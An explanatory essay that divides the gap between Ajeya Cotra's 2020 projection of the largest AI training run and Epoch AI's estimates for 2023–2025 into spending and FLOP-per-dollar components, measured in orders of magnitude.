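# Splitting the gap between projected and actual AI training compute into spending and price-performance

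## What was projected, and how a compute gap divides in two

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), so a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP.

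A training run is the process that uses those operations. A neural network starts with random internal settings. It produces an answer to an example, and the training program adjusts the settings to make a better answer more likely next time. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this a massive amount of trial and error, and gives the example of a network that works through a million labelled photographs until it can tell dogs from cats. Bigger networks need more operations for each example, and someone has to buy or rent the chips that perform them. The largest run at any given date is the final training run that used the most compute of all those completed by then.

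### Why the 2020 report forecast the largest run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a long draft on when transformative AI might arrive. The draft uses the term to mean software whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution's. In a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she later gave a measurable version, in which the economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25, as it does now.

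That date is hard to forecast directly, so Cotra asked the narrower question of what year one AI project could afford the compute to train a single model that would have that effect if copied and used everywhere. She acknowledged that the two dates could differ. Several specialised models might have the effect sooner than one general model, and a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay it even after the compute became affordable.

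Similar forecasts date back to the 1990s, when, Cotra told Filan, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. She thought their dates came out too early because they underestimated the cost of finding the program that such a machine would run. In machine learning, training finds that program, so her report needed the budget for one enormous training run rather than the price of one computer, which the older forecasts had used.

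In its summary of the report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, gives several good reasons to base a forecast on compute. Many methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Compute also has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms.

Cotra asked how much compute would be required and how much would be affordable. To estimate the requirement, she used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. One counts the operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and another counts the operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Epoch AI's summary gives their medians as about 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. The three anchors with the most combined weight start from a network roughly the scale of the human brain, and Cotra gives them medians between about 10³¹ and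 10³⁸ FLOP. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

Nobody can score the requirement side yet, because nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs. To estimate when a project could afford 10³¹ FLOP, though, Cotra had to project how much developers would spend on each year's most expensive training run and how many operations a dollar would buy. Outsiders can estimate the FLOP count and cost of the largest run in each year since, so these projections can be compared with what happened.

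Cotra said in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the draft, that most of her effort had gone into the framework's structure and that the quantitative estimates were very much in flux. She also published three forecasts (best guess, conservative and aggressive), so anyone making a comparison has to say which one they use.

### Compute as spending times FLOP per dollar

The compute of a run equals the money that went into it multiplied by the operations each dollar bought:

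C = S × P

C is the run's training compute in FLOP. S is spending, the dollars attributable to the compute of that one run. P is FLOP per dollar, and it counts only operations that the run really performed. Since P is by definition C divided by S, the identity cannot fail; only the estimates that go into it can. It holds for the projected run and for the actual run, and dividing one by the other gives

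C actual / C projected = (S actual / S projected) × (P actual / P projected)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(C actual / C projected) = log(S actual / S projected) + log(P actual / P projected)

In base-ten logarithms, one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). A doubling is 0.30 OOM and a tripling is 0.48 OOM. Researchers already use OOMs for this kind of data. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives a growth rate of 0.49 OOM per year for the cost of training runs between 2009 and mid-2022, so costs roughly tripled every year.

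An invented pair of runs shows what the logarithms are for.

| | Projected | Actual | Ratio | Gap in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (S) | $100 million | $400 million | 4 | 0.60 |
| FLOP per dollar (P) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Compute (C) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 1.00 |

The actual run used ten times the projected compute, a gap of 1.00 OOM, and spending accounts for 0.60 OOM of it. The split is calculated in logarithms because subtraction doesn't divide the gap cleanly between the two factors. In absolute terms, the gap is 18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising spending alone to its actual level adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and raising FLOP per dollar alone adds 3 × 10²⁵. The remaining half of the gap comes from the extra dollars buying operations at the better rate, so it depends on both factors. Changing the factors one after the other accounts for the whole gap, but spending's share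 is a third if it changes first and five sixths if it changes second. Its logarithmic share is 60 percent in either order.

Each part also has a sign, so the two can cancel. If spending came in at half the projection and FLOP per dollar at twice the projection, the parts would be −0.30 and +0.30 OOM and the gap in compute would be zero, although both forecasts missed by a factor of two. Percentage shares are meaningless when the gap is zero and nearly so when it is very small, which is a reason to report the parts in OOM first and percentages second. Early figures for 2025 look similar to this case, with spending below the projection and FLOP per dollar above it.

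### What counts as spending

S has to refer to the same thing on both sides of the comparison, and there are two easy ways to get this wrong.

The first mistake is to use a company's whole budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, define the compute of a final run as all the compute used to train that specific model, including post-training. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample, and each estimate has wide error bars, but final runs took a minority of the compute spending at all three. Comparing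 OpenAI's $5 billion with a projection for a single run would overstate spending by at least an order of magnitude.

The other mistake is to mix cost conventions. A developer that rents chips pays a flat rate per chip-hour (one chip for one hour), which includes energy and the network between chips. A developer that owns its chips pays for energy separately and uses up part of the chips' purchase price during the run, which is called an amortized cost. In Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimates based on cloud rental rates were, on average, around twice as high as estimates based on amortized hardware and energy.

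Neither choice changes how many operations the run performed. If a different convention doubles S, it must therefore halve P, which shifts 0.30 OOM between the two factors and leaves the total unchanged. Errors have the same effect, since overestimating the bill lowers FLOP per dollar by the same factor. The size of the compute gap is therefore much more reliable than its division into S and P, and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 OOM between the factors can result from an accounting decision.

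### Inside FLOP per dollar

P has parts of its own. When Denain and Wu put a price on a run whose FLOP count they know, they work out how many operations one chip really completes in an hour, divide the run's FLOP by that number to get chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly price. Their equation, turned round, gives FLOP per dollar:

P = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3600 / price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed the chip can reach. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes to useful training operations. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, memory and each other. The 3600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

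Denain and Wu's inputs give a wide range for how much compute a dollar buys, even on a chip whose speed is known. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the better-known H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but slower connections. At full speed it would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At 25 percent utilization it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷, so at $2 an hour a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Denain and Wu allow utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the lowest utilization and highest price, and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ at the highest utilization and lowest price. The two results differ by 0.67 OOM.

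Logarithms work on this formula too:

log(P ratio) = log(peak speed ratio) + log(utilization ratio) − log(price ratio)

The 3600 cancels because it is the same on both sides. A chip that is three times as fast but costs twice as much per hour adds 0.48 OOM for speed and subtracts 0.30 for price, a net gain of 0.18 OOM. Peak speed divided by price is hardware price-performance, which is what people usually mean when they say computing gets cheaper.

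Part of a rise in peak speed can come from the precision format, the number of bits used to represent each number, because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. For models whose developers state that they trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the peak from 9.89 × 10¹⁴ to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The chip and its hourly price stay the same, so FLOP per dollar rises by 0.18 OOM if utilization holds, as much as the gain from the faster chip in the last paragraph. A price-performance figure is therefore hard to interpret without its precision format, and a fair comparison with 2020 has to separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of shorter number formats.

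### Raw compute and effective compute

All of this concerns raw compute, the operations that chips physically perform. Much writing on AI forecasts uses a larger quantity. Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy, which extended Cotra's framework, defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, where "software" stands for the quality of the training algorithms. If 2025 algorithms reach with one FLOP what 2020 algorithms reached with ten, then each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest run the definition becomes

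effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × spending

and the growth rates of the three factors add, for the same reason that the OOMs do above. The last two factors are P and S. Only they belong in a decomposition of raw compute.

This distinction changes how to judge Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold. He attributes most of the difference to algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year against an expected 30 percent. On a log scale, those rounded figures imply that algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the yearly miss, so most of the miss in effective compute was not a miss in dollars or chips.

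Alexander also judges the two forecasters "pretty close" on spending and on the price of compute. But his figures are growth rates, and two forecasts can grow at the same rate from different starting points. He treats the length of training runs as a separate factor because his spending term covers chips and data centres in general. When S is the cost of one run, a longer run uses more chip-hours and so raises S.

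One practical reason to leave algorithms out is that their progress is hard to measure. Outsiders can find evidence of chips, hours and prices and count it. Algorithmic progress has to be estimated from experiments on how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result, and the estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a historical rate of 0.4 OOM per year for computer vision, with an 80 percent interval from 0.244 to 0.775. Over five years, the ends of that interval differ by more than 2.5 OOM, enough to obscure any difference between spending and FLOP per dollar.

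### The order of the work

1. Read the projected spending and the projected FLOP per dollar for a given year from Cotra's forecast, and multiply them to get the projected compute.
2. Estimate the FLOP count of the largest run that developers had completed by that year.
3. Put a dollar figure on the same run, under a stated cost convention and in dollars of the same value as the projection's. Where possible the figure should come from evidence about chips and prices. A cost that someone calculated from the FLOP count with an assumed utilization has a value of P built into it already.
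4. Divide the FLOP by the dollars to get the actual P, then take P apart into price-performance at a fixed number format, the change of format, and utilization.
5. Form the ratios of actual to projected, take logarithms, and check that the parts add up to the whole gap.
6. Vary the doubtful inputs, above all the cost convention and the FLOP estimate, and see whether the larger factor stays the larger one.

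## Reading the 2020 projection year by year

Three spending figures, one figure for FLOP per dollar and two growth rates are enough to reconstruct Cotra's best-guess projection for every year from 2020 to 2026. Cotra gave some of these figures for specific years. The values for other years have to be calculated from a growth rate, so a comparison in 2025 is more reliable than one in 2023.

### Spending

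When Cotra wrote, the most expensive publicly known training runs had cost a few million dollars at most. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that examines her model, gives roughly $1 million for the most expensive run in a published paper. That run produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which relies mainly on Cotra's figures, puts AlphaStar, the Go program AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 all in the low millions of dollars.

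Cotra guessed that the largest training run for an unreleased or proprietary model had already been about two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's and cost $2 million to $8 million. Hadshar quotes this estimate in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare Cotra's inputs with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The post reproduces many passages of Cotra's draft.

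Cotra thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her best guess for 2025 was $1 billion. She noted that this would mean doubling the cost of the largest run about every six months, which matched her understanding of the recent pace. At that pace, spending would rise from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion in five years, since a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. But starting from $80 million at the end of 2021, it would pass $1 billion before the end of 2023, so her three figures describe growth that slows from fourfold during 2021 to a little under twofold a year on average after that.

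The $20 million and $80 million figures are also floors ("at least"), unlike the $1 billion. Someone who thinks spending will quite likely exceed a floor has a central estimate above it. Treating the two floors as points on the curve therefore makes the projection somewhat low for 2020 and 2021 and, through interpolation, for 2022 to 2024, but doesn't affect 2025.

Cotra's argument for $1 billion rested partly on what companies such as Google could afford. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to scale up to runs costing "a few hundred million dollars", even if these produced little more than promising research results. That reasoning supports a few hundred million more directly than a billion, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million. But $1 billion was within the range of spending on single scientific projects. *Fermi estimate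 of future training runs* puts the yearly running cost of the Large Hadron Collider at $1 billion and the cost of a Mars lander at $1 billion to $3 billion.

Versions of Cotra's spreadsheet use different doubling times for spending after 2025. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra inviting readers to make their own forecasts with a template spreadsheet. A version with a two-year doubling time looks like that template, because it gives all six biological anchors equal weight and leaves the limits on algorithmic progress at zero. Hadshar, who built the tournament comparison in later copies of the spreadsheet, lists Cotra's value as 2.5 years.

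Cotra's text supports a two-year doubling time for spending up to 2026. She thought that an AI project in 2040 could and would spend about $100 billion on computation, and Hadshar quotes her conclusion that growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 "suggests a doubling time of about two years". Those amounts give 2.26 years. After 2040 she expected growth to slow until spending reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, a ceiling based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program. Hadshar's explanation of the 2.5-year figure includes that later slowdown, which probably accounts for the difference. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post and agreed that it made sense to apply the 2.5-year figure from 2025 onwards, so that reading is defensible too.

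The choice of doubling time barely changes spending in 2026, which comes to $1.41 billion with two years and $1.32 billion with 2.5 years, a difference of 0.03 OOM. The ceiling of 1 percent of American GDP has no effect either, since even the faster rate would not reach it until the early 2040s.

### FLOP per dollar

Cotra's spreadsheet has 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and a price that halves every 2.5 years. When the price of an operation halves, a dollar buys twice as many, so

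P(year) = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((year − 2025) / 2.5)

Five years contain two halvings. Going back from 2025 to 2020 therefore divides FLOP per dollar by four and gives 10¹⁷.

The 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between two historical trends. Under Moore's law, the doubling time had been one to two years until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years. Cotra considered the recent trend more informative, other things being equal, and thought it probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to extend the slower trend over a period several times as long as the decade it came from. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on its predecessor, the V100, which fitted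 a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* finds this too optimistic. It calls the argument from the A100 particularly weak, expects prices to keep halving every three to four years or more slowly, and gives about an 80 percent chance that hardware will miss the draft's milestones. One reader replied that large training runs might get cheaper faster than computing in general because of specialised chips, better networks and lower-precision arithmetic.

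Over five years, this dispute makes little difference. Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2020, a doubling time of 3.5 years gives 2.7 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 instead of 4 × 10¹⁷, which is 0.17 OOM lower. A doubling time of two years gives 5.7 × 10¹⁷, which is 0.15 OOM higher. The rate matters a great deal for a forecast to 2100, but for the training runs of 2023 to 2026, an error in the 2020 starting value could easily matter more.

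### The chip behind the 2020 value

Cotra later described where her starting value came from. She had used the V100 as her reference chip, at a rental price of about $1 an hour, and had assumed that training would achieve about a third of its peak speed. The V100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 125 trillion operations per second, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Those inputs give

1.25 × 10¹⁴ × ⅓ × 3600 / $1 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

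At $1.50 an hour, the result is 1.0 × 10¹⁷, exactly the value the spreadsheet implies. Cotra gives the price and utilization only approximately, which can account for the 0.18 OOM difference between the two results.

Hadshar's figures for AlphaStar support the same conclusion. She quotes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the run, which at a cost of about $1 million is about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

An outside estimate from the same year is slightly lower. A speaker quoted in AIwire (2020) calculated that training GPT-3, which took 314 zettaFLOP (3.14 × 10²³ operations), would take 155 years on a single V100 and cost nearly $4 million. That is about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, only 0.1 OOM below Cotra's starting value, but the inputs are quite different. To finish in 155 years, a V100 would have to average about 64 trillion operations per second, half its peak, and the speaker did assume record performance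 with no time lost to communication. The price works out to almost $3 an hour. Compared with Cotra's assumptions, the chip does about 1.5 times as much work per hour and costs two to three times as much.

The 2020 starting value also implies 16-bit training. With 32-bit numbers, a V100 peaks at only about 16 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed and $1 an hour, a dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the starting value. Cotra's hardware appendix is consistent with 16-bit training, because it counts a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers as a future gain.

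She put that gain at a factor of about two. Another factor of about three could come from moving data more efficiently, for instance by placing memory closer to the arithmetic units. Together these give a one-time improvement of about sixfold from specialising chips for deep learning, which she expected within five to ten years. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the other improvements she expected over roughly 20 years: a factor of three from more efficient transistors, and three factors of two from economies of scale and from spreading development costs over longer-lived designs. Combined with the sixfold gain, these multiply to 144.

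A 144-fold improvement over 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra's forecast of a doubling every 2.5 years gives a 256-fold improvement, somewhat more than the items on the list provide. She also expected progress from sources that nobody could yet name, and mentioned optical computing as one possible route. The 8-bit item is the important one for a comparison with 2025. Cotra allowed for shorter numbers at some point between 2025 and 2030 but didn't say how much of the gain would arrive by 2025, so it would be wrong to count the whole benefit of 8-bit training as something she missed.

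### The values for each year

The table gives the projection for the end of each year, in 2020 dollars. An asterisk marks a value that comes from interpolation or from extending a growth rate.

| End of year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ * | 2.0 × 10²⁴ * |
| 2021 | $80 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ * | 1.1 × 10²⁵ * |
| 2022 | $150 million * | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ * | 2.6 × 10²⁵ * |
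| 2023 | $283 million * | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ * | 6.5 × 10²⁵ * |
| 2024 | $532 million * | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ * | 1.6 × 10²⁶ * |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $1.41 billion * | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ * | 7.5 × 10²⁶ * |

The spending figures for 2022 to 2024 are interpolated between $80 million and $1 billion at a constant growth rate. Spending rises 12.5-fold over four years, so each year's figure is 1.88 times the last (the fourth root of 12.5). The 2026 spending figure uses the two-year doubling time, and all FLOP-per-dollar values come from the formula above.

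Only the 2025 row has no asterisk. For the years before it, the table assumes constant growth, which is the simplest assumption but makes spending growth drop abruptly from fourfold in 2021 to 1.88-fold in 2022. If growth had instead slowed steadily over the four years, spending would have reached about $470 million by the end of 2023, 0.22 OOM above the table. The interpolation alone could therefore explain a gap of that size between an actual 2023 run and the projection.

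The 2025 row has its own uncertainty because "2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The table uses the end, following Hadshar, who treats Cotra's spending forecast as referring to a date one year after the tournament's deadline at the end of 2024. The spreadsheet, however, describes its 2025 values as those at the start of the period. If that means January 2025, both factors reach their stated values a year earlier than in the table, and the projection for the end of 2025 rises to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Of the 0.27 OOM difference, 0.15 comes from spending and 0.12 from FLOP per dollar. A result for 2025 that depends on less than 0.3 OOM of compute is not a clear miss in either direction.

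### What the projection covers

The spending column covers only compute for the final training run. Cotra estimated separately that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much in the medium term.

Cotra's forecasts also refer to the date a developer completes a run. She expected a "non-trivial delay" between the first completed run of a given size and the first published one, so dating a run by its model's release can put it in the wrong row. Between 2021 and 2025, projected spending grows 1.88-fold a year and FLOP per dollar 1.32-fold, so projected compute rises by 0.39 OOM a year. If a run finished six months before its model's release, the projection for its completion date is about 0.2 OOM lower than the projection for the release date.

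The projection also covers unreleased models, so it is hard to show that it was too high, because outsiders may not know about the largest run. In 2020 the gap between public and private runs could have been large. GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of the projected 2 × 10²⁴, but Cotra's guess for private runs at the time of writing already extended to eight times AlphaStar's compute, or about 10²⁴.

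She called the hardware forecast "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in the draft. She had not read the detailed technical forecasts that semiconductor professionals write or interviewed any hardware experts, and she expected that talking to one could easily change her mind. These doubts apply to every year in the table, but her additional doubts about the far future don't, because the forecast seemed most solid to her up to about 2040.

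Neither factor has a probability range. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that both are point estimates, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar criticism of the price and algorithm forecasts in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. A reader can measure how far the outcome fell from the best guess, but can't check whether it fell within a range Cotra considered likely. Her conservative spending case is the closest she gives to a lower bound. At $300 million and the best-guess FLOP per dollar, the largest run of 2025 would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.52 OOM less than in the table.

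### What changed in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra revised her forecasts in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. In the passages Hadshar quotes, she revised the two factors in opposite directions. On spending, she wrote that a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard and that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely". She did not give a new figure in that passage to replace the $1 billion.

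Her revision of FLOP per dollar was far larger, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. She gave three reasons:

- The V100 was already on its way out in 2020. The A100, which arrived late that year, offered two to three times as much computing power per dollar.
- Big companies paid less than the V100's rental price of about $1 an hour, by another factor of two to three.
- Utilization had risen from about a third to perhaps 50 percent, a factor of 1.5.

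If the newer chip and the company discount each contribute a factor of 2.5, from within their ranges, the corrections multiply to 9.4, close to the 9.5-fold increase between the two forecasts. In OOM, the chip and the discount contribute 0.40 each and utilization contributes 0.18.

Most of this revision concerns the starting point. A V100 was the wrong chip for the end of 2020, and large buyers could already get better prices than the one Cotra used. If actual FLOP per dollar in 2025 is well above 4 × 10¹⁷, part of the gap already existed when she published, so not all of it can be attributed to unexpectedly fast progress in hardware. The discount for large buyers, like a change of cost convention, only moves part of a gap from one factor to the other.

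The 2020 values are still the right ones for testing the 2020 forecast, because substituting the 2022 value would remove an error that the comparison is meant to measure. With spending left at $1 billion, the substitution would also raise projected compute for 2025 to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### The tournament's forecasts

From June to October 2022, two years after Cotra's projection, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 89 experts. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar converted their forecast of chip prices into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for the same date.

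| Forecast | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute (FLOP) | Gap to the 2020 best guess for the same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess, 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| With her conservative spending, 2025 | $300 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | −0.52 OOM |
| With her 2022 FLOP per dollar, 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | +0.98 OOM |
| XPT superforecasters, end of 2024 | $35 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | −0.82 OOM |

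The XPT gap has two components. The superforecasters expected much lower spending than Cotra did (−1.18 OOM) but more FLOP per dollar (+0.36 OOM).

Their hardware number measures something slightly different from hers. They forecast the lowest price of a given speed on a widely used processor, based on the chip's retail price at release. Cotra's starting value came from a rental price and included a utilization of one third. Some of the numbers the tournament's forecasters used were also out of date. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on faulty data, and that many forecasters had taken their chip prices from an old Wikipedia article and so predicted worse prices than buyers could already get.

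On spending, many forecasters started from the cost of recent runs and applied a modest multiplier. One argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and another cited GPT-3's $4.6 million. Cotra had instead started from what companies could afford. Hadshar writes that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date had exceeded the tournament's median for 2024 but was more than an order of magnitude below Cotra's $1 billion for 2025.

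## Estimating the compute of the largest runs, 2023 to 2026

Few developers publish the training compute of their leading models, so nearly every actual figure in this comparison is an outside estimate. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it took only one compute figure, for Inflection-2, from the developer's announcement. It estimated the others, where it could, from the model's size, the chips used to train it or its test scores.

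### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies once and adds once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Training also needs a pass backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

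C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the token count includes every repetition. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

It is easy to use the wrong parameter count in this method. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and the estimate should include only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about ten.

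*Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, also explains how it counts operations. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so a developer who counts the pair as one would report half as much compute. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Counting them equally suits the comparison with Cotra, because C is then just the number of operations, and any saving from using numbers with fewer bits appears in FLOP per dollar.

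### Multiplying chips by time

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, to illustrate how to estimate training compute from hardware time. The model took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Assuming the V100s ran at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

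This calculation requires the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilization, and developers often leave out at least one. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization for large training runs. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 30 percent for large language models but are uncertain about the best rate. Using 50 percent instead of 30 raises the estimate by 0.22 OOM. A missing number format can cause a larger error. Epoch AI says it could change the estimate for MedBERT, a small medical model, by a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

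With full disclosure, the two methods should agree to within a factor of about two, but for the largest runs the available inputs are often so rough that the methods disagree by more. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak and 30 to 50 percent utilization, that comes to between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's compute estimate is 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 57 percent utilization. The run may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be off. The mismatch is at most 0.28 OOM, but it matters when splitting FLOP per dollar into its components, because calculating Grok 4's utilization from these two figures means dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

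### When developers disclose neither

For models with no usable details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores and known compute of other models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the model probably used. To test this method, it hid the compute of models for which it had a figure and tried to predict it. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The prediction for the largest Llama 3 model was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against an actual 3.8 × 10²⁵, but the prediction for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high.

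As training methods improve, a newer model can reach the same score with less compute, and the curve then overestimates its compute. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on compute used after training.

### The record holders

The table combines two editions of Epoch AI's data. Where they differ, it gives the newer figure first. The precision labels come from the older edition, which didn't include Grok 4.

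| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Evidence and stated precision | Held the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time; low | March to December 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 6 December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmarks; low | December 2023 to February 2025 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (earlier 4.6 × 10²⁶) | Chips, training time and company statements; high | February to July 2025 |
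| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ (earlier 6.4 × 10²⁵) | Benchmarks, for the earlier figure; low | Never |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3; "significant uncertainty", no range | Since July 2025 |

Epoch AI also lists GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is too close to GPT-4's estimate to count as a new record.

The revisions give some idea of how uncertain these estimates are. The estimate for Grok 3 fell by 0.12 OOM, although it was labeled "high precision". The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose by 0.52 OOM, to more than three times its earlier value, even though benchmark estimates are usually biased upwards. Neither revision changes the order of the record holders.

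Epoch AI's formal error bands are much wider. It uses three 90 percent bands, which extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest, because the evidence about its chips and training time is secondhand. That band, centered on the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. Epoch AI assigns bands by the kind of evidence rather than calculating one for each model, so GPT-4's true uncertainty may well be smaller. But even the narrowest band would put Grok 4 between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

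### Release dates and completion dates

Epoch AI's tables date models by release, whereas the projection dates them by when training finished. This makes little difference for GPT-4. If its training run ended before January 2023, it should be compared with the 2022 projection of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it nearly matches. Either way, Gemini Ultra is the largest run as of the end of 2023.

The record for the end of 2024 is much less certain. Going by release dates, it is still Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Grok 3 came out only seven weeks into 2025. According to Epoch AI, xAI's first Colossus data center had capacity equal to 100,000 H100s from 2 September 2024. If xAI had started training Grok 3 that day, using every chip at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the run would have reached 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-December and the older estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ in mid-January.

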